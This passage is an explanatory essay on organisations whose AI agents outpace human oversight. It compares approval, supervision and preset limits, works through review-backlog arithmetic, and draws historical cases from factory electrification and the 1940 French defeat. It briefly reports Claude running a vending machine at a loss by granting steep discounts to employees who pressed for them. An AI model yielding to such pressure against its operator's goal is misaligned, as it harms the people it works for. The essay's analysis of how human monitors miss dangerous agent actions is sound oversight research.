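# How organisations adopt AI agents that outpace their command and oversight

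## What fast AI agents change for managers and commanders

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. Companies, armies and public bodies now give agents work that people used to handle at every stage, such as writing and testing code, answering customers or drafting plans. Agents can do much of this in minutes, at any hour, and many can run at once, but the people who authorise and check the work are no faster than before.

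An organisation whose AI agents work faster than it can oversee them can slow them to the pace of its approvals, let them run and lose track of what they do, or change who authorises and checks what, and when. It can also hold agents back in one department while losing track of them in another. The outcome depends partly on how good the agents are and partly on managers' beliefs about how long things take, including some that nobody may ever have put into words.

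### Agents, tempo and authority

An agent works in a loop, unlike a program that answers one question and stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes software that plans how to make progress, acts through the tools it has, observes the result, and repeats.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices to make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that staff asked for, but by the end of the month the machine had lost money because it kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them. The loss built up across many small decisions, so a check of any one of them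 would probably have missed it.

To illustrate the other terms, suppose an online shoe shop puts an agent in charge of its complaints mailbox. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, refunds the customer, books a courier to collect the shoes and checks that the refund went through.

*Tempo* is the rate at which an organisation observes, decides, acts and corrects itself, such as how quickly a shop notices that a batch of boots is splitting and stops selling it. Soldiers know a version of this idea as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of the American strategist John Boyd, who held that the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the loop describes a single decision-maker and leaves out the limits on each person's authority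 and the communication between levels of command. An agent can complete its own loop in seconds inside an organisation that needs a week to complete its loop.

A *tempo assumption* is a belief, often unstated, about how long a step takes, built into a plan, rule or procedure. For example, a shop owner can sensibly check refunds every Friday as long as no clerk can do much damage in a week. Laws can contain similar assumptions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act, whose drafting began before agents were in wide use, tacitly treats a system's risks as fairly stable once it is on the market. That is harder to assume for agents that adapt as they work.

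*Reach* is the number and kind of systems or people that an agent's actions can affect. An agent that can write to only one customer at a time gains a great deal of reach if it is allowed to write to the whole mailing list at once, even though it is no faster or smarter than before.

A *command structure* determines who may decide what, who reports to whom, and how information and orders travel between them. In the shop, a clerk may refund up to €50, the supervisor handles anything larger, and the supervisor tells the buyer about faulty batches. Richard and colleagues, using a scheme from the command theorists Alberts and Hayes, argue that agents change who decides, who communicates with whom and who knows what, all at once and often without anyone in the organisation choosing this. Their military example is an agent that picks which sources to query, and so determines what information the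 commander has to reason with. In the shop, an agent that selects which complaints the buyer sees would take over part of the supervisor's job, even if the organisation chart stayed the same.

*Doctrine* is an organisation's accepted account of how its people should use its tools, taught to staff and written into procedure. The shop's doctrine is the refund chapter of the staff handbook. *Doctrinal lag* is the time between gaining a new capability and having the structure, training and rules to use it well. If the agent starts work in March and in November the handbook still describes clerks with paper forms, the lag is eight months so far.

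During that time the shop can make two kinds of mistake. *Underuse* means leaving a capability idle, or confining it to an old role, when it could safely do more, as when the agent drafts each reply and a clerk retypes it into the old form. *Misuse* means giving a capability work or authority that the organisation cannot check or correct in time, as when the agent is allowed to refund any sum and the Friday read-through remains the only check. The same permission may be underuse in a shop with good controls and misuse in one without them, because both depend on what the organisation can check.

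The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's February 2026 finding of a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more independence than users gave them. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Whether more independence would be safe depends on the checks around the agent, which a measure of capability does not assess.

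### Three forms of oversight

People can oversee an agent by approving each action beforehand, by watching it and stepping in, or by setting limits that software enforces. These methods differ greatly in how quickly people must react.

Under *prior approval*, often called "human in the loop", a person must agree before each action. The agent waits, so the person faces no deadline, but the agent can go no faster than the approver. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of requests grows. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the same decline as "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check by citing the company's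 own experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among routine requests and did worse the longer a session ran. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people guarding their own systems may do better. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also notes that someone who approves an overall plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out.

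*Supervision*, or "human on the loop", lets the system act while a person watches and can stop it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) contrasts this with prior approval, in which the process produces nothing without the person. A supervisor can only correct a process that runs anyway, and must notice a bad action, understand it and intervene before its effects become permanent. The supervisor may have an hour to redirect a courier sent to the wrong address, but no time to recall an email. Richard and colleagues add that when agents delegate to other agents, there is even less time between a failure and its consequences.

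Watching is also tiring. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as the machine does more, and so are least ready when most needed. A supervisor may instead read the logs once a week, which is less tiring, but can then correct mistakes only after they have happened.

A *preset limit* is a bound that software enforces without waiting for a human to react, such as a spending cap or a trading halt. Reid and colleagues list ceilings on how many subordinate agents may run at once and time limits after which an agent shuts down. People still have to choose the limits in advance, and a limit doesn't stop mistakes that stay within it. For example, an agent with a €50 cap on each refund can still issue a thousand mistaken refunds of €49.

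Organisations can combine these forms of oversight. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which routine work runs freely inside a declared boundary, and the system pauses for a person at fixed checkpoints or when something unusual happens, such as a mounting bill. Combining them matters more as each manager directly supervises more people or agents, a number known as the *span of control*. At OpenAI, two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times in the autumn of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that even where one human oversees one agent, the speed and volume of the agent's actions already strain the control of the legally responsible person.

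### Three calculations with invented numbers

The figures for the teams and the shop below are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.

**A faster coder.** A software team takes ten days to deliver a feature. Writing the code takes four of them, and agreeing what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing take the other six. Agents then make the writing ten times faster. The four days become 0.4, the six stay as they are, and delivery takes 6.4 days, which is about 1.56 times faster. In general, if a fraction p of the time goes to a step that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

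1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 0.4 and s is 10. Even if coding were instant, the team could deliver at most 1/(1 − p), or 1.67, times as fast. A manager who expects tenfold faster delivery because coding is ten times faster is assuming that the other six days of work also sped up tenfold. If the team also halved those six days, it would deliver in 3.4 days, nearly three times as fast as at the start.

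*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces the formula to the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 was concerned with adding processors to a computer. The paper applies it to people working with agents, where the slow part is human thought about whatever is new in the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested the formula on teams of agents that wrote code together. Jobs in which most steps depended on earlier ones gained almost nothing from more agents, and even jobs that split into independent parts gained less than the maximum the formula predicted.

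The formula treats work as a sequence of steps, but *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on the design of computer chips, points out that real workflows overlap and that agents may speed up the checking too, which raises p. Overlap can also reduce the time saved, because producing work sooner doesn't help if finished work was already waiting for a compulsory review.

Observed figures are consistent with the arithmetic. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites estimates by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among developers using autonomous agents, commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Slow review and testing may not explain the whole gap between commits and releases, since users may not want that many more releases.

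A team's agents submit 60 changes to its software each working day. Its one reviewer has a *review capacity* of 40 changes a day, meaning the amount of output that people can check properly in a given time. The backlog therefore grows by 20 changes a day. After ten days, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait five working days for review. Each further day adds half a day to the wait. The team can address this in several ways, each with drawbacks.

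- It can slow the agents to 40 changes a day and give up a third of their output. If much of that third was safe, this is underuse.
- It can check less thoroughly. Over an eight-hour day the reviewer has twelve minutes for each of 40 changes, or eight minutes for each of 60. Nobody needs to decide on this course; a hurried reviewer drifts into it.
- It can check a sample. If the reviewer picks 40 at random and one change in fifty has a serious fault, about two faulty changes a week go out unseen. Sorting by risk first should lower that number, provided the sorting is good.
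- It can automate checks, enough to clear 20 changes a day without a person. An AI checker may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. Reid and colleagues cite a study of over 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.
- It can add reviewers. A second one raises capacity to 80 a day and clears the backlog in ten days, at the cost of another skilled salary.

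*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that in policing, real oversight uses up the time, attention and expertise that the new tool was supposed to free. The same objection applies to the last option, especially where checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations choose before the queue forms, by setting a maximum load for each reviewer and a rule that slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or brings in more people once the queue exceeds that load. They also suggest planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would expose the drift towards shallower checks.

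*Detection delay* is the time between an unwanted action and the moment someone responsible learns of it. Suppose a clerk in the shoe shop misreads the refund rules and gets every refund wrong. The clerk issues five an hour over a 40-hour week, so the owner finds 200 wrong refunds at the weekly check. An agent with the same misreading, issuing 100 an hour day and night, would get 16,800 wrong in the same week, 84 times as many. Speed accounts for a factor of 20, and the rest comes from working through nights and the weekend.

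Better accuracy helps less than one might hope. An agent that gets only one refund in a hundred wrong still makes 168 mistakes in the week, nearly as many as a clerk who gets all 200 wrong. An agent that gets every refund wrong would exceed the clerk's total unless someone noticed within two hours or a preset limit halted it after 200 refunds. Checking only on Fridays, as the owner still does, now allows far more damage.

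### Eight cases

Four historical cases and four current ones show organisations meeting this problem under different pressures. American factories had decades of peacetime to adapt to electric motors, while the French army of 1940 had no such time. Radar allows a comparison of command systems that used roughly the same device, and in automated trading machines act faster than any human can react. Among the current cases, military decision tools test human approval under threat, Amazon's software teams test review capacity, and OpenAI's research staff test span of control and detection delay. Ordinary companies and public bodies show what happens when agents arrive in procedures designed for people. The cases can be compared by the pace each organisation assumed, where the mismatch first showed, and what people then changed.

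## Electric motors in American factories, 1880s to 1920s

American manufacturers began driving machines with electric motors in about 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), compared this delay with the slow productivity gains from computers. The delay has since become a standard example of underuse, in which owners bought a new source of power but fitted it into factories built around the old one. That account explains part of the forty years, but for much of the rest, owners who kept their steam engines were probably right to do so.

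### The steam-driven factory

In a steam factory, one engine drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran from those down to the machines. Owners had to place the machines in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work, so half-finished goods often travelled back the way they had come. Belts also ran up through holes in the ceilings. An article on the History News Network attributes the multi-storey factories of the time to this dependence on a single engine.

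The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory stopped.

### From one motor per factory to one per machine

In 1895 a Columbia University professor visited the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which had switched from steam and water to electricity from a dam upriver. The motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor ran 1,200 looms through the mill's shafts. The mill gained cheap power from a distance but changed little else, much as a firm may now add AI agents without changing its workflow.

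Under *group drive*, each motor turned a short shaft that powered one group of machines. Engineers were already trying this in the early 1890s. The General Electric plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 separate shops. An owner could now shut down one department while the others worked, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so a 25% saving on fuel lowered total costs by at most about 0.75%. A software team likewise gains little if agents speed up only a small part of its work.

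*Unit drive* gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so a factory could need five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive. The benefit was a better layout, because owners could put machines in the order of the work and run cranes where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building. Buildings could also be lighter because they no longer had to support shafting. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe the single-storey plants that resulted, in which materials moved along a line of machines without doubling back.

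In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarising what manufacturers had told engineering meetings, where owners with disappointing results may have been less keen to speak.

### When the gains came

Devine compares the spread of motors with productivity estimates by the economist John Kendrick. The last two columns below are indexes, with 1879 at 100.

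| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | over 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 14% from 1899 to 1909, 12% from 1909 to 1919 and 72% from 1919 to 1929. David wrote that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economist Robert Solow had said the same of computers in 1987.

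Economists also use a broader measure, *total factor productivity*, which compares output with labour and capital together. In manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, according to David and Wright. They found that growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a cause that most factories shared. Electrification could be that cause, but so could several other changes of the 1920s, and national totals cannot separate their effects.

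*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. It compares the change in each mill after it electrified with the trend in mills that did not. Output per worker rose by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. Mills that ran on electricity alone produced about 10% more per worker than mills with no electricity, while mills that used it alongside steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

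That is good evidence that partial electrification worked poorly, but the comparison with full electrification does not follow each mill over time, so better management may account for some of the gap. The reports also do not record how the mills arranged their motors. Damron infers by elimination that reorganisation produced most of the gain. Extra spindles and horsepower explain little of it, and electrified mills neither ran noticeably more night shifts nor made more valuable cloth.

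### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a factory takes time and labour that could have gone into making things. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that national statistics miss most of this investment, and so understate productivity growth when a major technology is new and overstate it later.

Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a week. The owner takes ten of them off production to work out a new layout and train the others, and output falls to 900. Measured output per worker drops by 10%, because the statistics count a new building as an investment but not a better plan for using the old one. Once the layout is ready, the ten return to production and the 100 workers make 1,200 chairs a week. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, although the real improvement on the old layout is a fifth. On a graph, measured productivity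 dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. A manager who judged the new layout by its first few months would abandon it before output rose.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made their estimates for computers. After adding the uncounted investment that goes with hardware and software, they put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official level. Applying the idea to factories of 1910 is an analogy, and the factory figures support it only loosely. Output per hour never fell from one decade to the next. Total factor productivity in manufacturing barely changed between 1909 and 1919, but the war disrupted investment in those years. Owners were also adding motors to plants that still had their old equipment, and the statistics did count that spending. Output per unit of capital had been falling since 1879, well before motors were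 common.

### Which part of the delay made sense

Until about 1900 large factories had little reason to give up steam. The engineer Louis Bell reported in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper for small amounts of power, but large steam engines were efficient and the young electric utilities could not supply big factories cheaply, if at all. According to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), the inflation-adjusted price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902. It then fell by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves in 1909, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57% of it. Damron found that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, and that this advantage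 disappeared beyond that distance.

David and Wright attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to the fact that cheap power did not justify replacing factories that still worked. Some invented figures show why. Suppose an old steam plant makes a bale of cloth for $90, of which $60 is labour and $30 is other running costs. A new electric plant needs only $45 of labour and the same $30, but it must also earn $20 a bale to repay the cost of building it, which brings the total to $95. The owner of the steam plant should keep it, because the money that built it is already spent. A newcomer has to pay the $20 for either design, so steam would cost $110 a bale and electricity $95, and the newcomer should choose electricity.

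Damron's mills followed a similar pattern. After 1915 the great majority of new mills started with electricity, while many older ones kept their steam engines or water wheels. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those 19 had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns with no other electrified mill. Mills that ran on water power, which cost almost nothing once the wheel was in place, were slower to switch than mills that had to buy coal.

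With the same figures, a 50% rise in wages alone would raise the old plant's cost to $120 a bale and the new plant's to $117.50, making it worthwhile to rebuild. Wages did rise this much. War and then legislation cut off mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier. David and Wright treat this rise as a second cause of the 1920s surge, alongside electrification, because more expensive labour gave employers a reason to reorganise the work and to choose and keep workers more carefully.

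Their comparison with other countries fits this explanation too. Japan industrialised later and had less steam plant to write off, and by 1930 its factories had gone further in the change than American ones. British factories caught up by the end of the 1930s, after Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. Latecomers could also copy designs that Americans had spent decades working out, so having less old equipment is only part of the explanation.

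Price and equipment that was already paid for therefore explain most of the delay before about 1914, at least in existing factories. They do less to explain why owners who had already bought motors kept thinking in terms of shafts. The engineer H. C. Spaulding complained in 1891 that manufacturers did not yet see electricity as a way to distribute power inside a plant. Crocker's reports of large gains were in print by 1901, yet unit drive became the usual method only around the end of the First World War and in the 1920s. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer argued that group drive still suited many factories, and under some conditions it may have.

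The length of the doctrinal lag depends on when the capability arrived, and a shorter lag leaves less delay to blame on managers. The lag is about forty years counting from the first factory motor, about twenty from Crocker's reports, and ten or less from the arrival of cheap utility power, which David and Wright date to between 1914 and 1917.

### Challenges to David's account

*Diffusion of general-purpose technologies* (Goldfarb, 2005) found that electric motors were slow to spread in urban transit, printing and papermaking because they were hard to adapt to each particular job. Once engineers had a workable solution, adoption was generally quick. If that holds elsewhere, many owners accused of underusing electricity were waiting for equipment that did not yet exist. Evidence from machine tools supports this. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products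 for individual motors, and alternating-current motors, though cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, could not easily change speed.

Another objection is that electricity's economic effects have been overstated. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) recalculated productivity growth in the American private economy from 1899 to 1941, allowing for a better-educated workforce, and got 1.3% a year, against Kendrick's 1.7%. They rejected the claim that spillovers from electricity into other industries drove this growth, and attributed it to the ease with which new firms and methods displaced old ones. Their findings weaken claims about electricity's effect on the whole economy more than claims about its effect on factories. Damron notes that, by the estimates of David and of Bakker and colleagues, electrification accounted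 for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth from 1919 to 1929.

The timing of the surge is also weaker evidence than it looks. David himself points out that any cost-saving technology has its largest effect on productivity growth after half of the industry has adopted it. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, producers switch fastest around the halfway mark, and each saving has a larger proportional effect because average costs have already fallen. Motors passed half of factory power in about 1919, so a surge in the 1920s could have come even if factories had not rearranged their machines. But cheaper power alone could not have raised output per hour by 72% in ten years, because driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs.

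The dates of factory electrification are not a good guide to how quickly later technologies will spread. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found in *General Purpose Technologies* that electrification spread faster and more evenly across the economy than information technology had, and David warned against using the dynamo's history to predict how the computer would spread.

### Why the case covers only underuse

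A motor did one thing, and only when someone switched it on. An owner who used motors badly paid for spare capacity or put up with a clumsy floor plan. Motors could injure people and start fires, but they could not place orders, change prices or pass work to other motors, so owners did not have to worry about decisions being made without their knowledge. After the change to unit drive, a fault that had once stopped a whole room stopped only one machine. Owners could therefore take decades over the change without losing control, and the worst that usually happened was that a competitor with a newer building undersold them.

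## France in 1940: an army that expected a slower war

Germany invaded France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940. Its soldiers crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, in north-eastern France, on 13 May, and its tanks reached the English Channel a week later, cutting off the strongest Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June. Unlike the American factory owners, the French army had only a few days to learn that it had misjudged the pace of change, and had to do so while under attack.

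French planners expected the Germans to take much longer to arrive, and French commanders, trained to prepare every move thoroughly, responded late at almost every stage. The evidence for both points is strong, but it is harder to show that the mistaken expectation and the late responses decided the campaign. France also had poor troops at Sedan and had sent its main reserve elsewhere, and some German generals expected a slower war too.

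### The methodical battle

French officers called their doctrine the *bataille conduite*, or conducted battle, which English-speaking historians usually call the methodical battle. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* describes units moving to a strict timetable between lines on the map. An attack began with shelling. The infantry then advanced, typically a kilometre or two, with the tanks keeping to its pace, and stopped at the line headquarters had set. The gunners aimed at the next stretch of ground, moving their guns forward if it was out of range, and the infantry advanced again.

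Generals well behind the front made the important decisions, because only they could coordinate the guns of several divisions. A battalion commander who saw an opening could not take it on his own initiative, since troops who advanced ahead of the timetable might be hit by their own artillery.

The army defended a continuous front. If the enemy broke through, commanders brought up reserves to seal the gap (*colmater*) and counter-attacked only after careful preparation. This had worked in 1918, when attackers on foot grew tired and outran their supplies while the defenders' reserves arrived by train and lorry. The method depended on the assumption that a breakthrough would slow down before the defenders had finished preparing. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* describes French commanders still waiting for the German advance to lose momentum after it had broken through.

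The army had good reasons for this caution. In August 1914 French infantry had charged without reconnaissance or artillery support and suffered terrible losses, and between the wars France had fewer young men than Germany and relied on conscripts. However, Passmore (2026), in *French infantry tactics in the Maginot Line advance posts*, shows that the army's 1936 instruction gave more weight to movement and initiative than the 1921 version, after years of argument among officers. A commentator in the newspaper *La France militaire* complained in 1939 that the army still had not accepted that more centralisation meant less speed and surprise. Small Wars Journal similarly concludes that the drafters of the 1936 manual expected battles to move somewhat faster but saw no need to change how generals commanded them.

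### Two weeks to the Meuse

The shortest way to Sedan from Germany ran through the Ardennes, wooded hills that General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, called Europe's best tank obstacle. According to Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2013; German original 1995), French planners thought that a German force would need five to nine days to get through the Ardennes and could not reach the Meuse in under two weeks. The blog The History Man at Large (2020) puts the French estimate at nine days or more, based on the assumption that German infantry would have to march and fight its way there on foot.

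German troops reached the Meuse on 12 May, about 57 hours after the invasion began, and attacked across it at Sedan the following afternoon. Downstream at Houx, in Belgium, a few of General Erwin Rommel's men had crossed before midnight on the 12th.

In 1938 the French general Gaston Prételat ran an exercise in which seven German divisions, some of them motorised, attacked through the Ardennes, and the French defence collapsed. He concluded that the Germans would need at most 60 hours to reach the Meuse and one day to cross it, a total of 84 hours. In 1940 the Germans began their attack across the river after about 82 hours. The army had worried that publishing Prételat's result would damage morale, and it kept basing its plans on the longer estimate.

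That estimate made it seem safe to leave Sedan weak. The 55th Division, which held the sector, consisted mainly of reservists over 30 who had spent more time pouring concrete than training. A second division was due to finish moving in on 13 or 14 May, which would have been early enough if the Germans had needed two weeks. In April, General Charles Huntziger, who commanded the Second Army there, asked for four more divisions to work on the defences, and his superiors refused. But on 7 May Huntziger himself said he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*.

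### Tanks, guns and aircraft

Germany attacked with about 2,400 tanks. France alone had at least 3,300, and the Allies together had almost twice as many guns as the Germans. Many French tanks were also better protected. The Char B1 had 60 mm of armour and the Hotchkiss 45 mm, against 30 mm on the Panzer IV, one of the best German tanks. At Stonne, a village south of Sedan, one Char B1 took 140 hits and kept going, and its crew knocked out 13 German tanks.

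French tanks had drawbacks too. Many had one-man turrets, so the same man had to command, load and aim, and few had radios. Some were slow and needed refuelling after two hours. The army had also scattered a large share of its tanks among infantry units, whereas the Germans concentrated theirs and sent more than 700 to Sedan. The French were short of tanks at the decisive point because of their doctrine for distributing them, not because they had too few overall.

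Aircraft are a better material explanation. Germany had about 5,600 against fewer than 3,000 for the Allies, and nearly 1,500 supported the attack at Sedan. They also let the Germans attack sooner than the French expected. French planners thought the Germans would halt at the river until their heavy guns caught up, and many of those guns were stuck in traffic in the Ardennes. But General Heinz Guderian, who commanded the tank corps at Sedan and had fewer guns than the defenders, used bombers instead. Eight hours of bombing caused only 56 French casualties and destroyed no bunker with a direct hit, but it cut the telephone cables, most of which lay in the open, and drove many gunners from their positions. The French had correctly predicted how slowly German artillery would move, but they wrongly assumed that the Germans would have to wait for it.

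### One counter-attack, hour by hour

General Pierre Lafontaine commanded the 55th Division. Above him were a corps, Huntziger's army, an army group, General Alphonse Georges's command of the whole north-eastern front, and Gamelin. These six levels communicated mainly by telephone and courier. The army had spent 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment, according to Small Wars Journal, and Gamelin's headquarters at Vincennes, outside Paris, had no radio of its own.

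The table gives a timeline of Lafontaine's attempt to retake the ridge at Bulson, a village south of Sedan from which the French could have threatened the German bridgehead. The two armies set their clocks an hour apart and accounts mix the two times, so the times in the table are accurate only to about an hour.

| 13–14 May | French | Germans |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | Defenders under bombardment since morning | Infantry start crossing the Meuse |
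| 19:00 | Lafontaine receives two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks; a false report of German tanks at Bulson starts a panic | No tanks across the river |
| 01:00 | Lafontaine still has not ordered the attack | Engineers finish a bridge |
| 04:00 | Lafontaine orders the attack | Still no tanks across |
| 07:30 | Left column starts the last 2 km to the ridge | First tanks have just crossed |
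| 08:45 | Left column reaches the ridge | Tanks arrived minutes earlier |
| 10:45 | Right column reaches its starting line; Lafontaine orders a retreat | Heavier guns and tanks arrive |

French planners had expected the advance to take about two hours. It took nearly 14 from the time Lafontaine received the troops, and most of that passed before he gave any order. He had a plan by 20:00 but wanted his corps commander's instruction to carry it out, and spent hours driving between command posts to find him. Weapons and Warfare attributes the delay to his training in careful preparation, to faulty communications and to roads full of fleeing soldiers.

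Faster tanks would have saved little of this time. The last two kilometres took 75 minutes, under a tenth of the total. By the formula used earlier for the software team, covering them instantly would have made the whole operation only 1.1 times as fast. The tanks could drive at 24 km/h but covered that stretch at less than 2 km/h, partly because doctrine required them to stay with the infantry. If Lafontaine had given his order at 21:00 and everything after it had taken the same time, his men would have reached the ridge before 02:00, several hours ahead of the first German tank. Blocked roads might have delayed them more in the dark. Still, Frieser judges that a quick attack by the units Lafontaine had would have "plunged the Germans into crisis".

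The false report of German tanks went up the French chain of command faster than the orders to counter-attack came down. RallyPoint's *dark days of spring* recounts how Georges told a general from the supreme headquarters that the front at Sedan had caved in and that German tanks were at Bulson. He had heard of the tanks hours before any crossed the river. The general suggested using France's three armoured divisions to pinch off the bridgehead, but Georges did not think it would work.

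A much larger counter-attack failed in a similar way. Weapons and Warfare describes a plan to attack the bridgehead with two reinforced corps, the only French attempt of the campaign on that scale. General Jean Flavigny's forces included a tank division and a motorised division. According to Weapons and Warfare, he had been ready before the war to mass more tanks than many of his colleagues thought sensible. On 14 May he postponed the attack and spread his tanks along some 20 kilometres of front to block the roads. His attack the next day was late and weak. Flavigny made this decision out of the habit of sealing a gap first, not out of ignorance of new methods, since he understood massed armour.

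Marc Bloch, a medieval historian who served in 1940 as a captain in charge of fuel supplies for the French First Army, wrote *Strange Defeat* later that year. His best-known line, quoted in Understanding Society's *Strange defeat* (2022), is that "the metronome at headquarters was always set at too slow a beat". He thought the fighting troops adjusted no better than the staff. He also seems to have thought the generals were slower than those of the previous war, since The Spectator (1949) reports his view that they disengaged their armies more slowly than General Joffre had in 1914. Bloch saw the campaign from one army's headquarters, in the north and not at Sedan, and Trinity College Dublin cautions that he wrote without access to the archives. His account is therefore better evidence of how slow headquarters felt from within than of what caused the defeat.

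### German commanders at the front

German tanks carried radios, so a commander could redirect them during a fight. At Bulson, shells from the smaller German guns bounced off French armour, and radio helped the German crews drive round the French tanks and fire from behind. Guderian crossed the Meuse on the first day and could see which crossing had succeeded. Lafontaine had moved his command post to Bulson, about ten kilometres from the river, and depended on reports that arrived late or were wrong.

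German officers called their approach *Auftragstaktik*, or mission command. A superior set the goal and left subordinates to decide how to reach it. After the 10th Panzer Division's other attempts to cross had failed, Sergeant Walter Rubarth and ten men took seven bunkers on their own initiative and opened the way for the division. Colonel Hermann Balck's regiment strayed into the neighbouring division's sector and knocked out bunkers that were holding up that division. A French officer who did the same would have left the area his artillery plan covered.

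Robert Doughty, who had written about French doctrine in *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985) and the battle in *The Breaking Point* (1990), warned against making the German side look too modern. In a chapter of *Challenging the United States Symmetrically and Asymmetrically* (Matthews, 1998), he wrote that the Germans won several encounters by slim margins and owed more to infantry than to tanks or aircraft. Passmore cites the historian Marco Sigg, who found that generals, notably Guderian and Rommel, often used mission command as an excuse for disobedience.

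### Why the doctrine was slow

The political scientist Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), argued that states shape their doctrines to fit the balance of power, and that armies tend to stagnate until civilians intervene. France had fewer people and less industry than Germany and needed Britain as an ally, so it planned to hold out until the Allies were stronger. French ministers mostly left doctrine to the generals, while British ministers pushed the air force towards fighter defence, which came to depend on radar.

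If Posen is right, French leaders had a reason to want a slow war, and the two-week estimate may have been partly wishful. They could still have misjudged the pace, but ministers would share the blame, because a minister who looked closely at Prételat's exercise could have asked why it had led to so little change.

*Imagining War* (Elizabeth Kier, 1997) explains French doctrine through domestic politics and the army's own culture. The French left feared that a professional army would threaten the republic, and at the end of the 1920s parliament cut conscription to one year. French officers were convinced that men with so little training could not carry out fast attacks, so they adopted a defensive doctrine that demanded less of them. Kier includes culture in the explanation because German or British officers might have drawn a different conclusion from the same law. On this account, a better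 estimate of German speed would not have made the French army plan for a faster war, because its slow pace came from what officers believed about their own soldiers.

Passmore's chronology partly supports the link between short service and the methodical battle. New infantry regulations in 1929 warned against initiative just as service fell to one year, and the shift towards movement in 1936 followed the return of two-year service. But the top-down method was already in the 1921 instruction, issued when conscripts served longer. Short service may therefore explain why the army kept the methodical battle, but not why it adopted it.

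### How much pace explains

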